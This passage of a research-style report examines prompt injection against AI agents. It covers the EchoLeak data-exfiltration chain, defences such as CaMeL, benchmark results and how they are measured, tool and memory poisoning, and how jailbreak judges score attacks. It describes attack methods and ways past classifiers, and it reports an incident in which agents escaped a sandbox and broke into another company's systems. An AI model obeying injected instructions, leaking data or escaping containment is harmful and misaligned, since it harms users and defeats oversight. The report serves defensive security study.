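The flaw could have leaked anything in Copilot's working context, including the chat history and retrieved files. Microsoft fixed it on its servers in May 2025 and disclosed it on 11 June. *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in the database of the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE, lists the flaw's severity as 9.3 out of 10.

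Nobody is known to have used EchoLeak against a victim, although it has a reputation as the first real-world attack of its kind. Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected, and GCVE's public record *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA that lists exploitation as "none". The case shows that the whole chain could work on a live product, but not how often such attacks occur.

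Only steps 1 to 3 depended on the model following a stranger's text. The link filter and the list of approved sites were ordinary software, and the data would have stayed inside the company if either had worked. Willison (2025) recognised a pattern he had already seen in a dozen products. He calls it the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. Removing any one of the three stops this kind of theft, even if the model would still follow malicious text.

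### Training, filters and confirmation

OpenAI trains its models on successful attacks from its own automated attackers. The one built for Atlas can watch a simulation of how the agent responds to a draft injection, including the agent's private reasoning, and then revise the draft. This attacker found strategies that had not appeared in human red teaming or outside reports, some of which led the agent through dozens of steps. The December 2025 announcement of a retrained Atlas agent doesn't include attack success rates from before and after retraining, so outsiders can't judge how much it helped. Retraining also can't cover attacks that neither OpenAI nor its attacker has found.

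A classifier is a second model that the attacker must fool. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that this makes attacks harder but guarantees nothing, because the classifier makes mistakes too. EchoLeak's email got past one by looking like normal business correspondence. Ravia blames a shortage of realistic examples for training such classifiers, though his company sells a competing product. Poisoned tool descriptions can also look legitimate, because they can present a harmful action as something the tool needs in order to work. When Liu and colleagues added a filter to two of their models, most attacks still succeeded.

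Asking the user to confirm risky actions gives them a chance to stop an attack before it does damage. Atlas asks before it sends an email or completes a purchase. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues worry that tired or overloaded people will approve unsafe actions, which is plausible, although they offer no measurements. Confirmation also fails if the software doesn't recognise an action as risky. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could contact outside servers, but it ran one simple network test without asking. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, a malicious instruction in a code file could make the agent use that command to send out passwords. In EchoLeak, the user had no action to confirm because the leak happened when Copilot displayed its answer.

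Monitoring can catch an attack while the attacker is still refining it, but it helps less when the first attempt succeeds. David C recommends logging the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls, since a run of failed calls may be an early sign of an attack.

### Limiting what the agent can do

The defences described so far try to stop the model from following a bad instruction, or to catch it when it does. Limiting permissions instead reduces the damage a successful attack can do. David C favours a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of the person whose text it is processing. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then have no more access to the company's files than the stranger does. OpenAI similarly suggests using Atlas logged out unless the task needs an account.

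Following the rule strictly would make an email assistant less useful, because people want it to look things up and send replies. An attack can use any permission that remains. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes an agent limited to a few approved functions, including sending mail. An injection can still make it send sensitive data in a plausible message.

Choosing the right permissions is harder for an agent than for a phone app because an agent's job changes with each request. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats translating a request in ordinary language into exact permissions as an open research problem. The software that enforces those permissions must also withstand attack. The paper cites an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated test environment through shared infrastructure and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

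### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

Another approach is to choose the agent's actions before it reads any outside content. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs of this kind. In one, an agent looking for invoices gives each file to a separate model that may answer only yes or no. A malicious file can cause that model to count it wrongly as an invoice, but it can't make the agent open other files.

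CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, applies the idea to a wider range of tasks. Suppose a user asks the system to send a summary of some meeting notes to a colleague, Julie.

1. A planning model sees only the request and the tool descriptions. It writes a short program that finds the notes, has them summarised and sends the result to Julie.
2. Ordinary software runs the program. It gives the notes to a second model, which has no tools and can only return text.
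3. The software stores the summary without showing it to the planning model.
4. Before each tool call, the software checks where the data came from and whether the operator's policies allow it to go there.

If the notes contain an instruction to email them to a competitor, the second model may well be fooled, but it can't send anything, and the program's only sending step goes to Julie. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this guarantee control-flow integrity, which means the agent can take only actions from a plan based on trusted information. Unlike the protection from training or classifiers, this guarantee holds however persuasive the injected text is.

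The guarantee covers which actions the agent can take, and this leaves several openings:

- An injection in the notes can still change what the summary tells Julie.
- If the program has a branch, such as paying an invoice only when it is overdue, false information can select the wrong branch.
- If the program takes an address or an amount from outside text, only the operator's policies can stop a bad value, so the protection depends on how well someone wrote them.
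- The planning model trusts the tool descriptions. A poisoned description could therefore shape the plan itself.

The guarantee can also fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL. They asked the coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants over Slack, and planted an instruction in the applicant database. The coordinator never acted on the instruction, but it pasted the summary containing it into a request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. The researchers' fix sends outside data between agents through a separate channel that the planning models can't read. With this fix, no attack on their benchmark succeeded, but they did not design new attacks to defeat it.

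CaMeL makes agents less useful. On a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks given to teams of agents, it lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The separate channel lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest. The rate fell partly because the planning model must write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any. The researchers added descriptions of the output formats to make this workable. They ran CaMeL without any data policies, so an operator who adds strict ones may see a larger drop.

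This drawback should keep shrinking if stronger models write better plans, as these results suggest. It is less clear how much better planning can help with requests that can't be planned without reading the outside text. OpenAI advises Atlas users against prompts like "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", because wide latitude makes it easier for hidden instructions to take effect. CaMeL would struggle with the same prompt because the plan depends on what the emails ask for.

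### Whether the problem can be solved

David C expects prompt injection to remain a residual risk because he thinks LLMs resemble a "confused deputy", a program that an attacker tricks into using privileges the attacker lacks. Programmers can usually repair a confused deputy, but he considers LLMs "inherently confusable". OpenAI's December 2025 post on Atlas similarly describes prompt injection as "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compares it to online scams. Outside experts quoted in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025) called the risks "a feature not a bug".

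The main counterargument is that attacks now succeed much less often. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack worked on Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's 129 browser scenarios. It also reports that on a Gray Swan benchmark, the success rate within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. If the trend continues, the remaining risk might become small enough for most uses, even without a theoretical guarantee.

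The improvement is real, but the zero rate applies only to Anthropic's own products with two extra safeguards switched on, one that scans incoming text and one that blocks dangerous actions. Without them the rate was 3.7%, so a company building its own agent on Opus 5 can't assume it will get the same protection. Other developers' models have not all improved as quickly. In the results quoted by Schneier on Security, GPT-5.6 Sol did less than one percentage point better than its predecessor, GPT-5.5.

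The two sides are also partly answering different questions. David C and OpenAI doubt that anyone can rule out every attack, and a falling success rate doesn't contradict that. A 0.2% rate may be acceptable for an assistant that only summarises public web pages, but it is much less reassuring for one that can transfer money.

The impossibility argument does not rule out systems that are safe to use. Pant and colleagues' argument excludes designs in which separate software decides what the model may do, and David C recommends such safeguards. These designs can already prevent whole classes of harm when an agent can plan its task in advance, even if an injection fools the model. Nobody has yet shown how to do this for a general-purpose agent that has to take new instructions from what it reads, so the residual success rate of attacks on those agents still needs to be measured.

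## Measuring attacks that arrive through tools and documents

A tester can score a chatbot by reading its replies, but an agent sends emails, edits files and buys things, so the tester has to check what it did. Testers usually run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated copy of its working environment with its own mailbox, files and accounts, where a successful attack harms nobody.

### The procedure

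Suppose the library with the chatbot also has an agent that handles its email. A test of that agent runs like this:

1. The tester sets a legitimate task with a result that software can check. Staff ask the agent to read offers from three local halls and book the cheapest one for the reading group.
2. The tester picks one entry point and puts the hostile text there, in this case in one hall's email. Everything else the agent reads stays clean.
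3. The hostile text pursues a goal that the task doesn't require but the agent's permissions allow, such as sending the membership list to an outside address.
4. The agent does the task, and the tester inspects the sandbox. The attack succeeded if the list went to that address, whatever the agent told the staff.
5. The tester checks separately whether the agent booked the right hall.
6. The tester restores the sandbox to its starting state before the next attempt.

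Step 5 matters because an agent can avoid leaking the list by giving up whenever an email looks odd, but then it fails to book a hall. Testers therefore need three rates: how often the agent completes the task without an attack, how often it completes the task under attack, and how often the attack succeeds. The PIGuard filter would look much better if testers reported only the third rate, because that would leave out the fact that it roughly halved the number of ordinary tasks Gemini 2.5 Pro completed.

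Runs without an attack also show how often the agent does damage by itself. OpenAI tested its models in simulated workplaces where ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions make mistakes likely. GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unwanted outcome in 18.8% of tasks and GPT-6 Astra in 3.4%. A tester who counted every leaked file as a successful injection would include accidents like these. Testers can avoid most of this confusion by putting an address in the hostile text that appears nowhere else and counting only the files sent to it.

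Checking only the final state can miss an attack that the agent later reverses. In tests of poisoned tool descriptions, Liu and colleagues saw some agents carry out the hidden instruction, notice the damage and undo it. A file that the agent deleted and then restored looks untouched at the end, so the tester should also log every action.

### AgentDojo and the agent-hijacking tests

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues turned this procedure into a shared benchmark, AgentDojo, in 2024. It pairs 97 user tasks in simulated office, Slack, travel and banking environments with attackers' goals to make 629 test cases. Software checks the environment to see whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's goal, so nobody has to interpret what the agent wrote.

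A low success rate for AgentDojo's ready-made attacks could be misleading. In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, a part of NIST that later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published tests of an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. After red-teamers from the UK's AI Safety Institute helped develop new attacks for this model, the best one succeeded 81% of the time. The US institute also added more serious attacker goals, such as getting the agent to run an unknown program, and recommended reporting the success rate for each goal because the average hid large differences between them.

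Developers still use AgentDojo, a public benchmark, to compare defences. According to VentureBeat, a pair of guardrails from Meta cut attack success on it from 17.6% to 1.75%. This is weak evidence of how the guardrails would handle new attacks, because the adaptive searches described earlier got past several other filters in the same environments.

### Separate rates for separate ways in

Developers usually publish results by surface, the kind of environment the agent works in. Anthropic used three surfaces in its system card for Claude Opus 5. In the table, each percentage is the share of all attempts that succeeded, and the number in brackets is how many scenarios had at least one successful attempt. All the models had extended thinking on, which lets them reason before they act.

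| Surface and safeguards | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, off | 0.56% (13 of 40) | 0.31% (7 of 40) | 0.45% (8 of 40) | 7.03% (23 of 40) |
| Coding, on | 0.18% (4 of 40) | 0.09% (5 of 40) | 0.41% (11 of 40) | 2.09% (15 of 40) |
| Graphical interface, off | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 2.25% (4 of 14) | 0.82% (4 of 14) | 7.14% (7 of 14) |
| Graphical interface, on | 0.25% (1 of 14) | 1.46% (4 of 14) | 0.46% (3 of 14) | 5.11% (8 of 14) |
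| Browser, off | 3.70% (11 of 129) | 0.93% (9 of 129) | 29.7% (71 of 129) | 31.5% (81 of 129) |
| Browser, on | 0% (0 of 129) | 0% (0 of 129) | 0% (0 of 129) | 0.08% (1 of 129) |

With safeguards off, Sonnet 5 resisted attacks better than Opus 5 in the browser but worse in a graphical interface. Mythos 5 did about as well as Opus 5 in coding, but browser attacks succeeded eight times as often on Mythos 5 as on Opus 5. If results were averaged across the three surfaces, including more scenarios of one kind could change the ranking.

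The table is less useful for ranking the surfaces, because they were attacked differently. Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, made 200 attempts at each coding and graphical scenario. Professional red-teamers supplied the browser attacks, and each browser scenario had ten attempts. A higher rate in the browser may reflect better attacks as well as a more exposed agent.

Pooling results within a single benchmark hides the same kind of difference. In a later Gray Swan test, attacks on Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded 1.0% of the time within 15 attempts. Anthropic breaks that figure down into 4.1% in graphical interfaces, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in tool use. The 4.1% rate is the relevant one for an operator whose agent controls a desktop through its graphical interface.

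A single attack surface can have several entry points. The library's agent might read the same malicious instruction in an email, a calendar invitation or an attached price list, and its software may label and filter each differently. The tester should plant attacks with the same goal in every place an outsider can write to and record the results for each place separately.

It also matters whether the agent is sure to see the attack. The chance of harm during a task is a product of three probabilities:

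$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{read})\times P(\text{followed}\mid\text{read})\times P(\text{completed}\mid\text{followed}).$$

Anthropic selects its browser environments so that the agent always views the attack, which fixes the first factor at 1. This saves effort when comparing models, but the result overstates the risk on an ordinary browsing task, where most pages are harmless. For a document store, a low first factor may protect the user, because the system might never retrieve the hostile document.

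OpenAI logged these stages separately in a test with a simulated message board that contained improper instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra both found the board in at least 97.5% of runs. Sol engaged with it in 84% and followed the instructions in 52%, while Astra engaged in 27% and never followed them. A single success rate would not have shown that Astra engaged with the board at all. OpenAI repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so the rates don't predict behaviour in ordinary use.

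### Testing with safeguards off and on

The 31.5% for Opus 4.8 in the browser is the share of attempts that succeeded, about 406 of 1,290 (ten in each of 129 environments). At least one attempt succeeded in 81 environments, so an attacker with ten tries would have succeeded in 63% of the environments.

For the same model with safeguards on, VentureBeat quotes an attack success rate of 0.5% from the Opus 4.8 card, or about six of 1,290 attempts. The Opus 5 card gives 0.08%, or one attempt. The later figure is for auto mode, Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards, so the most likely explanation for the difference is that the company improved or changed the safeguards between the two tests.

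Which figure applies depends on how a company uses the model. VentureBeat points out that the 0.5% applies to Anthropic's own browser products, and that developers who build their own agents through the API get the model without those products' safeguards. These developers should start from the 31.5%. That figure doesn't apply to Claude Cowork, the product in which Anthropic ran the later tests, because Cowork always runs with at least some safeguards.

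If a report gives only the attack success rate with safeguards on, readers can't tell whether the model or the safeguards stopped the attacks. In Anthropic's earlier browser tests, between 8.0% and 13.8% of attempts succeeded against the four models alone, compared with 1.4% to 2.4% with improved safeguards. The safeguards narrowed the gap between the most and least resistant models from 5.8 percentage points to 1.0. If an operator later has to turn off a safeguard because it blocks legitimate work, the differences between the models become important again.

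Auto mode has two layers: probes that scan incoming text and a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. Anthropic says they fail independently because they act at different points. If each layer let through 10% of attacks, 1% would get past both if the failures were independent, but up to 10% could if the same attacks tended to beat both. A tester can check for independence by running each layer alone and then both together, but the Opus 5 card gives only the combined result for the browser.

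The browser table in that card also doesn't report a completion rate for the users' tasks. Auto mode stopped every attack on Opus 5, but the table doesn't show how much legitimate work it also stopped.

No attack succeeded in the 129 scenarios that tested Opus 5 with auto mode on, but the true success rate could still be about 2%. According to the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic generated its browser attacks by testing Opus 4.7 and then applied them to newer models. If the Opus 5 test used the same attacks, as the matching descriptions suggest, it shows only that auto mode stopped attacks written for an older model. Attackers who could study Opus 5 with auto mode on, and revise their pages after each block, might succeed more often.

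### When a safeguard helps the attacker

Switching on a safeguard can also raise the attack success rate. When one of Anthropic's classifiers flags a request as dangerous cyber or biology content, an older model may answer instead of the one the user chose. For Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, the older model is Opus 4.8, which is easier to attack in coding environments.

In the coding tests for the Fable 5.1 card, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the valid requests sent to Fable 5.1. Attacks succeeded on 9.77% of the requests Opus 4.8 answered and on none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The published attack success rate of 9.26% for Fable 5.1 therefore reflects almost entirely how Opus 4.8 performed.

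The same arrangement probably explains why Opus 5's rate in those 40 coding scenarios rose from 0.56% in its own card to 2.68% in the later one. In the later test, Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the requests sent to Opus 5. Sonnet 5, which never handed requests to another model, stayed at about 0.3%. Both cards have a column for results without injection safeguards, but the later card's column shows results with the other classifiers running.

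The classifiers may still be worth having, since they exist to prevent a different harm. Handing over to Opus 4.8 did not visibly raise the failure rate in the Gray Swan benchmark, where one of 1,653 runs failed after a handover and four of 5,471 failed without one. Shade had trained against earlier Claude models, which may have made Opus 4.8 especially easy for it to attack. A test of the whole system has to record which model answered each request.

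### The Gray Swan benchmark

Different developers rarely report results on the same set of attacks. The main exception is the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark. Gray Swan runs it, but built it with the US and UK government institutes and with developers whose models it now compares. The benchmark grew out of a public competition described by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), whose team includes staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

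The version in the Opus 5 card has 28 scenarios. In each, an attacker tries to make an agent do something harmful and irreversible, such as leaking private data, destroying files or sending money. Gray Swan removed duplicates from the contestants' attacks, and the test uses 1,130 that worked on several models. The benchmark therefore resembles a fixed catalogue of attacks that arrive through tools.

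| Model | One attempt | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |

A single attempt on Sol succeeded more often than 15 attempts on Opus 5. Meta's Muse Spark did best among the models from other companies, at 16.5%, while OpenAI's smaller GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna were at 30.4% and 43.9%. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have had some. This difference should, if anything, have favoured Anthropic's competitors.

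How the attacks were chosen may matter more. Models that served as targets in the competition tend to do worse on the benchmark because contestants tailored their attacks to those models. For this reason, Anthropic warned readers not to compare Gemini 3.1 Pro directly, and in its next card it left out all the models that had been targets. Leaving them out makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't show how the remaining models would fare against attacks designed specifically for them.

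### Why Opus 5 has two scores

On the Gray Swan benchmark, the attack success rate within 15 attempts against Opus 5 is 2.0% in its own card and 4.8% in the Fable 5.1 card. OpenAI reports 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra on the same measure, but the conditions differ across the three figures.

| | Opus 5, first result | Opus 5, second result | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition rounds, 2026 | First quarter | First and second quarters | First quarter and April |
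| Attacks | 1,130 | 1,804 | 1,810 |
| Scenarios | 28 | 37 | Not given |
| Safeguards | No extra ones | Standard classifiers, with handover to an older model | A version with safeguards enabled |
| Success within 15 attempts | 2.0% | 4.8% | 8.5% |

Both the attacks and the classifiers changed between the Opus 5 results, but the new attacks are the likelier cause of the rise. Anthropic found that handovers didn't weaken the Fable models on this benchmark, and GPT-5.6 Sol also did worse on a larger set, going from 20.0% to 27.0% in OpenAI's card.

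Suppose every scenario counts equally and the original 28 still averaged 2.0%. The nine new ones would then have to average

$$\frac{37\times 4.8\%-28\times 2.0\%}{9}\approx 13.5\%.$$

This is only a rough guide, because some of the new attacks may belong to old scenarios. But it shows how a few newer scenarios could more than double the overall rate even if the model doesn't change.

The 4.8% is the right figure to compare with Astra's 8.5%, because the two attack sets are almost the same size and come from the same period. By that measure, attacks succeed nearly twice as often against Astra as against Opus 5. Using the 2.0% would wrongly suggest a fourfold difference. The better comparison is still rough, because OpenAI doesn't specify which safeguards it enabled and the Claude models ran without Anthropic's safeguards against injection.

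Fable 5.1 scored 1.0% on the larger set, the lowest rate Anthropic had reported on it. That rate is based on only five successful attacks in 7,124 runs. Gray Swan later reported 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon, also with up to 15 attacks, but that figure is comparable to these results only if Gray Swan used the same attacks.

### A stronger attacker in the same scenarios

Low scores on this benchmark don't mean agents can resist a determined attacker. The Fable 5.1 card also introduces a stronger version of Shade, which Gray Swan trained for longer and on more varied attacks. The table shows Opus 5's results against this version in the 40 coding scenarios, again with thinking on.

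| Test of Opus 5 | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|
| Original Shade, no extra safeguards | 0.56% | 13 of 40 |
| Original Shade, with classifiers and handover | 2.68% | 27 of 40 |
| Stronger Shade, with classifiers and handover | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Stronger Shade, with injection probes as well | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |

The probes blocked most of the attempts that would otherwise have worked, but the attacker still succeeded in every scenario when given 200 tries. The ranking of the models also changed. Opus 5 did better than Fable 5.1 against the original attacker. The stronger attacker succeeded in 56.87% of its attempts against Fable 5.1 and 19.47% against Sonnet 5.

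Anthropic regards this as a stress test rather than a realistic threat. The attacker had practised on the test scenarios and could try each one 200 times, whereas a real attacker wouldn't know the victim's exact setup and would risk detection with each attempt. This is a fair point about the 90.93%, but it applies equally to the 0.56%, because the original Shade had also practised on these scenarios and had the same 200 attempts. The low rate therefore came partly from a weaker attacker, and it would have been wrong to take it as evidence that Opus 5 was safe for coding. Anthropic plans to use the stronger attacker as its main coding test from now on.

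### OpenAI's internal test

OpenAI runs its own test with GPT-Red, its automated attacker. Resistance to indirect injections rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for Astra, which means attack success fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. OpenAI averages the result over queries to the model under attack, so the figures don't show in how many scenarios the attacker eventually succeeded.

GPT-Red successfully attacked the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios in a private copy of the competition's set, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. OpenAI did not train GPT-Red on these scenarios or goals. The difference in success rates suggests that the attacks people wrote for the competition may understate what an automated attacker can do.

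Since Astra trained against GPT-Red, it may have learned to resist that attacker's attacks in particular. The Gray Swan results are consistent with this. The success rate of attacks on Astra fell by a factor of 18 on OpenAI's test, but on Gray Swan's outside test, the rate of success within 15 attempts fell only by a factor of about three. The two tests use different units, so these factors aren't directly comparable.

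The two tests also give different results for OpenAI's earlier models. The internal rates come from an August update that TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported.

| Model | OpenAI's test, per attempt | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

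Luna did best on the internal test and worst against the attacks from the Gray Swan competition. The differences between models on the internal test are small and may not mean much, but the Gray Swan differences are large.

OpenAI has retired two saturated injection tests, "Connectors" and "Search and Function-Calling", and Anthropic has likewise stopped reporting the Agent Red Teaming benchmark. GPT-5.5 scored 0.963 against known attacks on the connectors test, according to VentureBeat, while Sol scored 96.23% against GPT-Red's attacks. Because the attacks differ, the similarity between the scores is a coincidence and doesn't mean that progress had stalled.

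GPT-Red has also attacked an agent outside a sandbox, one that ran a vending machine autonomously in OpenAI's office. According to TechRepublic, the attack made the agent cut its prices, sell an item worth over $100 for 50 cents, and cancel someone else's order. A single case can't give a success rate, but each result would be easy to check from the machine's prices and orders.

### Poisoned tool descriptions and memories

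Liu and colleagues tested 32 cases in which a tool's description contained a hidden instruction, with five runs per case. They restored the sandbox before each run and afterward looked for traces of the attack, such as a new file or a request to an outside server. Average success rates ranged from 72.3% for Qwen3 32B to 99.7% for GPT-4o. The attacks worked more often when the researchers altered a tool the agent already had (95.2%) than when they added a new one (82.8%).

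The exact percentages aren't reliable. The paper reports 160 runs per model, divided among six risk categories. In five of those categories, at least one model has a rate of 98%, but a category needs about 40 runs before one failed attack can leave a rate that rounds to 98%. Five such categories would require around 200 runs, more than the paper reports. The high rates are probably right in broad terms, since the researchers found physical evidence of the attacks.

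An attack on memory takes effect later, so testers need at least one session for the agent to form the memory and another for it to act on it. Pan and colleagues built 1,016 cases this way. In some, the attacker writes to the memory directly. In others, the agent learns from a history containing fabricated records, or draws a general rule from genuine experiences that were valid only in a particular setting.

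Each case pairs a clean memory with a poisoned one. A question is eligible only if the agent gives the expected answer both without any memory and with the clean one. The success rate is then

$$\text{ASR}=\frac{\text{eligible questions that the poisoned memory turned to the attacker's answer}}{\text{eligible questions}}.$$

Suppose an agent answers 70 of 100 questions correctly under both clean conditions, and the poisoned memory changes 35 of those answers to the attacker's. The success rate is 35 out of 70, or 50%, and it covers 70% of the questions. Counting only those 70 questions keeps the agent's ordinary mistakes out of the rate. But each model is then scored on a different set of questions, so testers can't use the rates to rank models directly. Testers could apply the same rule to other entry points by dropping tasks that the agent can't complete when nobody is attacking it.

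All six of the 2026 models that Pan and colleagues tested were vulnerable to every kind of poisoning, and the defences only partly helped. But the agents only answered questions about what they would do, so the study doesn't show how often a poisoned memory leads to a harmful action.

### Entry points without public figures

The best-known early measurement for document stores is *PoisonedRAG* (2024). Wei Zou and colleagues added five malicious texts for each target question to a collection of millions, and the system gave the attacker's chosen answer about 90% of the time. Their test covers both retrieval and the model's response to what it retrieves, and a tester needs to measure both. However, the study measured wrong answers rather than leaked files, so it doesn't give a success rate for attacks like EchoLeak.

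Public figures for current commercial models cover some entry points much better than others:

| Entry point | Public measurements | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | Anthropic's 129 browser environments, with safeguards off and on | Attacks fitted to the newest models |
| Mail and other connected accounts | OpenAI's retired connectors test | A separate rate for current models |
| Shared document stores | Academic tests such as *PoisonedRAG* | A rate for a commercial assistant, including retrieval |
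| Uploaded files | None reported separately by Anthropic or OpenAI | Rates for hidden text, metadata and images |
| Tool results | Gray Swan's coding and tool-use scenarios | Rates by who wrote the data |
| Tool descriptions | Liu and colleagues | Current models with safeguards on |
| Long-term memory | Pan and colleagues | How often outsiders can get text into memory |

Some of these gaps may be smaller than they look, because the pooled benchmarks can include emails and files. But a pooled rate doesn't help an operator decide whether to let customers upload documents. The operator would have to build a small test of the upload feature, with the same hostile instruction in visible text, hidden text, a metadata field and a picture. Each version needs separate runs, because one may reach the model when another doesn't.

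## Deciding which responses count as successes

A tester can often check the sandbox to see whether an attack on an agent worked. When the attacker wants text, such as instructions for a crime, a person or a program has to judge whether the reply counts as a success. The choice of judge alone can change the measured success rate from under 3% to 96%.

### Defining a success

The tester first has to write down what the judge should look for. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* lists four possible definitions of success: the reply breaks a policy, the model didn't refuse, the reply gives useful help towards a prohibited goal, or the model demonstrably completed the task. A single reply can meet one definition but not another. If someone asks how to steal card data and the model explains how shoppers can protect theirs, the model hasn't refused, but its reply gives no useful help with the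 theft.

In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) measured how much the treatment of unclear replies affects the success rate. Claude Opus 5 sorted 900 replies to jailbreaks into refusals, evasions, compliance and gibberish. Three later decisions about unclear replies raised the share of non-refusals from 42.3% to 58.7%, but the share of compliant replies only rose from 21.8% to 22.0%. In this set at least, counting compliant replies gave a much more stable success rate than counting non-refusals.

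One definition of success may not suit every kind of harm. Instructions for making a weapon help an attacker only if they are correct, whereas a threatening letter can do harm as soon as someone sends it. Testers also have to decide whether an attack counts as a success when the model tries to help but gives instructions that wouldn't work.

### Six kinds of judge

| Judge | How it decides | What it gets wrong |
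|---|---|---|
| Refusal-word matching | Counts a success if the reply contains no phrase from a list of refusals | Counts nonsense and off-topic replies, and misses replies that apologise and then comply |
| Trained classifier | Scores the reply using patterns learned from labelled examples | Can fail on languages, styles and attacks unlike its examples |
| Model with a written rubric | Applies the tester's instructions to the reply | Depends on the model and the wording, and can mistake harmful content in a story for harmless fiction |
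| Panel of models | Counts the votes of several judges | Repeats errors that the judges share |
| Human reader | Applies written guidelines to the reply | Works slowly, disagrees with other readers on borderline cases, and may not know whether technical instructions work |
| Check on the environment | Looks for a changed file, a sent message or a payment | Misses harm outside the places it checks, and can't assess harmful text |

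Classifiers can mark harmless responses as harmful or miss harmful ones. Human reviewers checked two judges for *MultiBreak* (2026), a multi-turn jailbreak benchmark. The safety classifier Llama Guard marked many harmless answers as unsafe. A GPT-based judge made that mistake far less often but agreed with the reviewers less often overall.

### Eight attacks under three judges

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* shows how much the choice of judge can change a result. The researchers ran eight attacks on three small open models (Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B), using 50 requests from AdvBench. They scored the results by matching refusal words, by using a trained classifier, and by having Qwen3 30B apply a published rubric called StrongREJECT. The rubric gives a refusal zero and scores other replies by how specific and convincing they are. The table combines the three target models,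 so each percentage is a share of 150 cases.

| Attack | Word matching | Trained classifier | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR (refinement) | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Rewriting by the target model | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| DeepInception (layered science fiction) | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| GCG (computed suffix) | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| AutoDAN (genetic search) | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
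| PAP (persuasion) | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Examples of compliant answers | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |

The low-resource-language attack translates each request into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, then translates the replies back into English. It ranks first under word matching and last under the rubric. The researchers read 50 of Vicuna's replies and found that 31 translated the request instead of answering it. Those replies contained no refusal, so word matching counted them as successes.

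Word matching can also miss successes. For persuasion against Vicuna, the rubric judge counted a success on all 50 requests, but word matching counted one on only 46. For the other four requests, every reply presumably contained a phrase from the refusal list, even though at least one reply to each went on to help.

The trained classifier found no successes for DeepInception, where the rubric found 56 out of 150, but it found many more than the rubric for the translation attack, so it isn't simply stricter. Part of the difference may come from how the researchers chose which replies to score. When an attack produced several replies, a separate model picked one for the classifier, while the rubric judge scored them all and kept the highest score.

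The number of replies and the structure of the search also affected the rankings. With the rubric as judge, rewriting beat DeepInception on Vicuna by 64% to 32% when rewriting had five separate searches of up to five rounds each and DeepInception had one reply per request. When the researchers cut rewriting to one search of up to five rounds and gave DeepInception five replies, DeepInception led by 66% to 16%. Because this change reduced rewriting's starting points as well as its replies, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the number of replies.

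In another experiment, the researchers sent Llama 2 each of the 50 requests 100 times without any jailbreak. One try per request had produced no successes under any judge. With 100 tries, the share of requests counted as successes was 100% under word matching, 80% under the classifier and 50% under the rubric. Some of the replies were incoherent text containing words from the request. One researcher read the replies and, using informal criteria, estimated the rate at roughly 42%.

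The 50% figure shows that a model that refuses once won't necessarily keep refusing, but judge errors may have raised it. If a judge's errors are independent, false alarms build up over repeated tries just as successes do. If the judge wrongly counts 1% of failed attacks as successes, a system that never gives a harmful answer would still appear to give one on 39.5% of goals after 50 tries. An error rate of 0.7% would be enough to produce an apparent success rate of 50% after 100 tries. The manual reading suggests that most of the rubric's successes were real, though a formal check would be more convincing.

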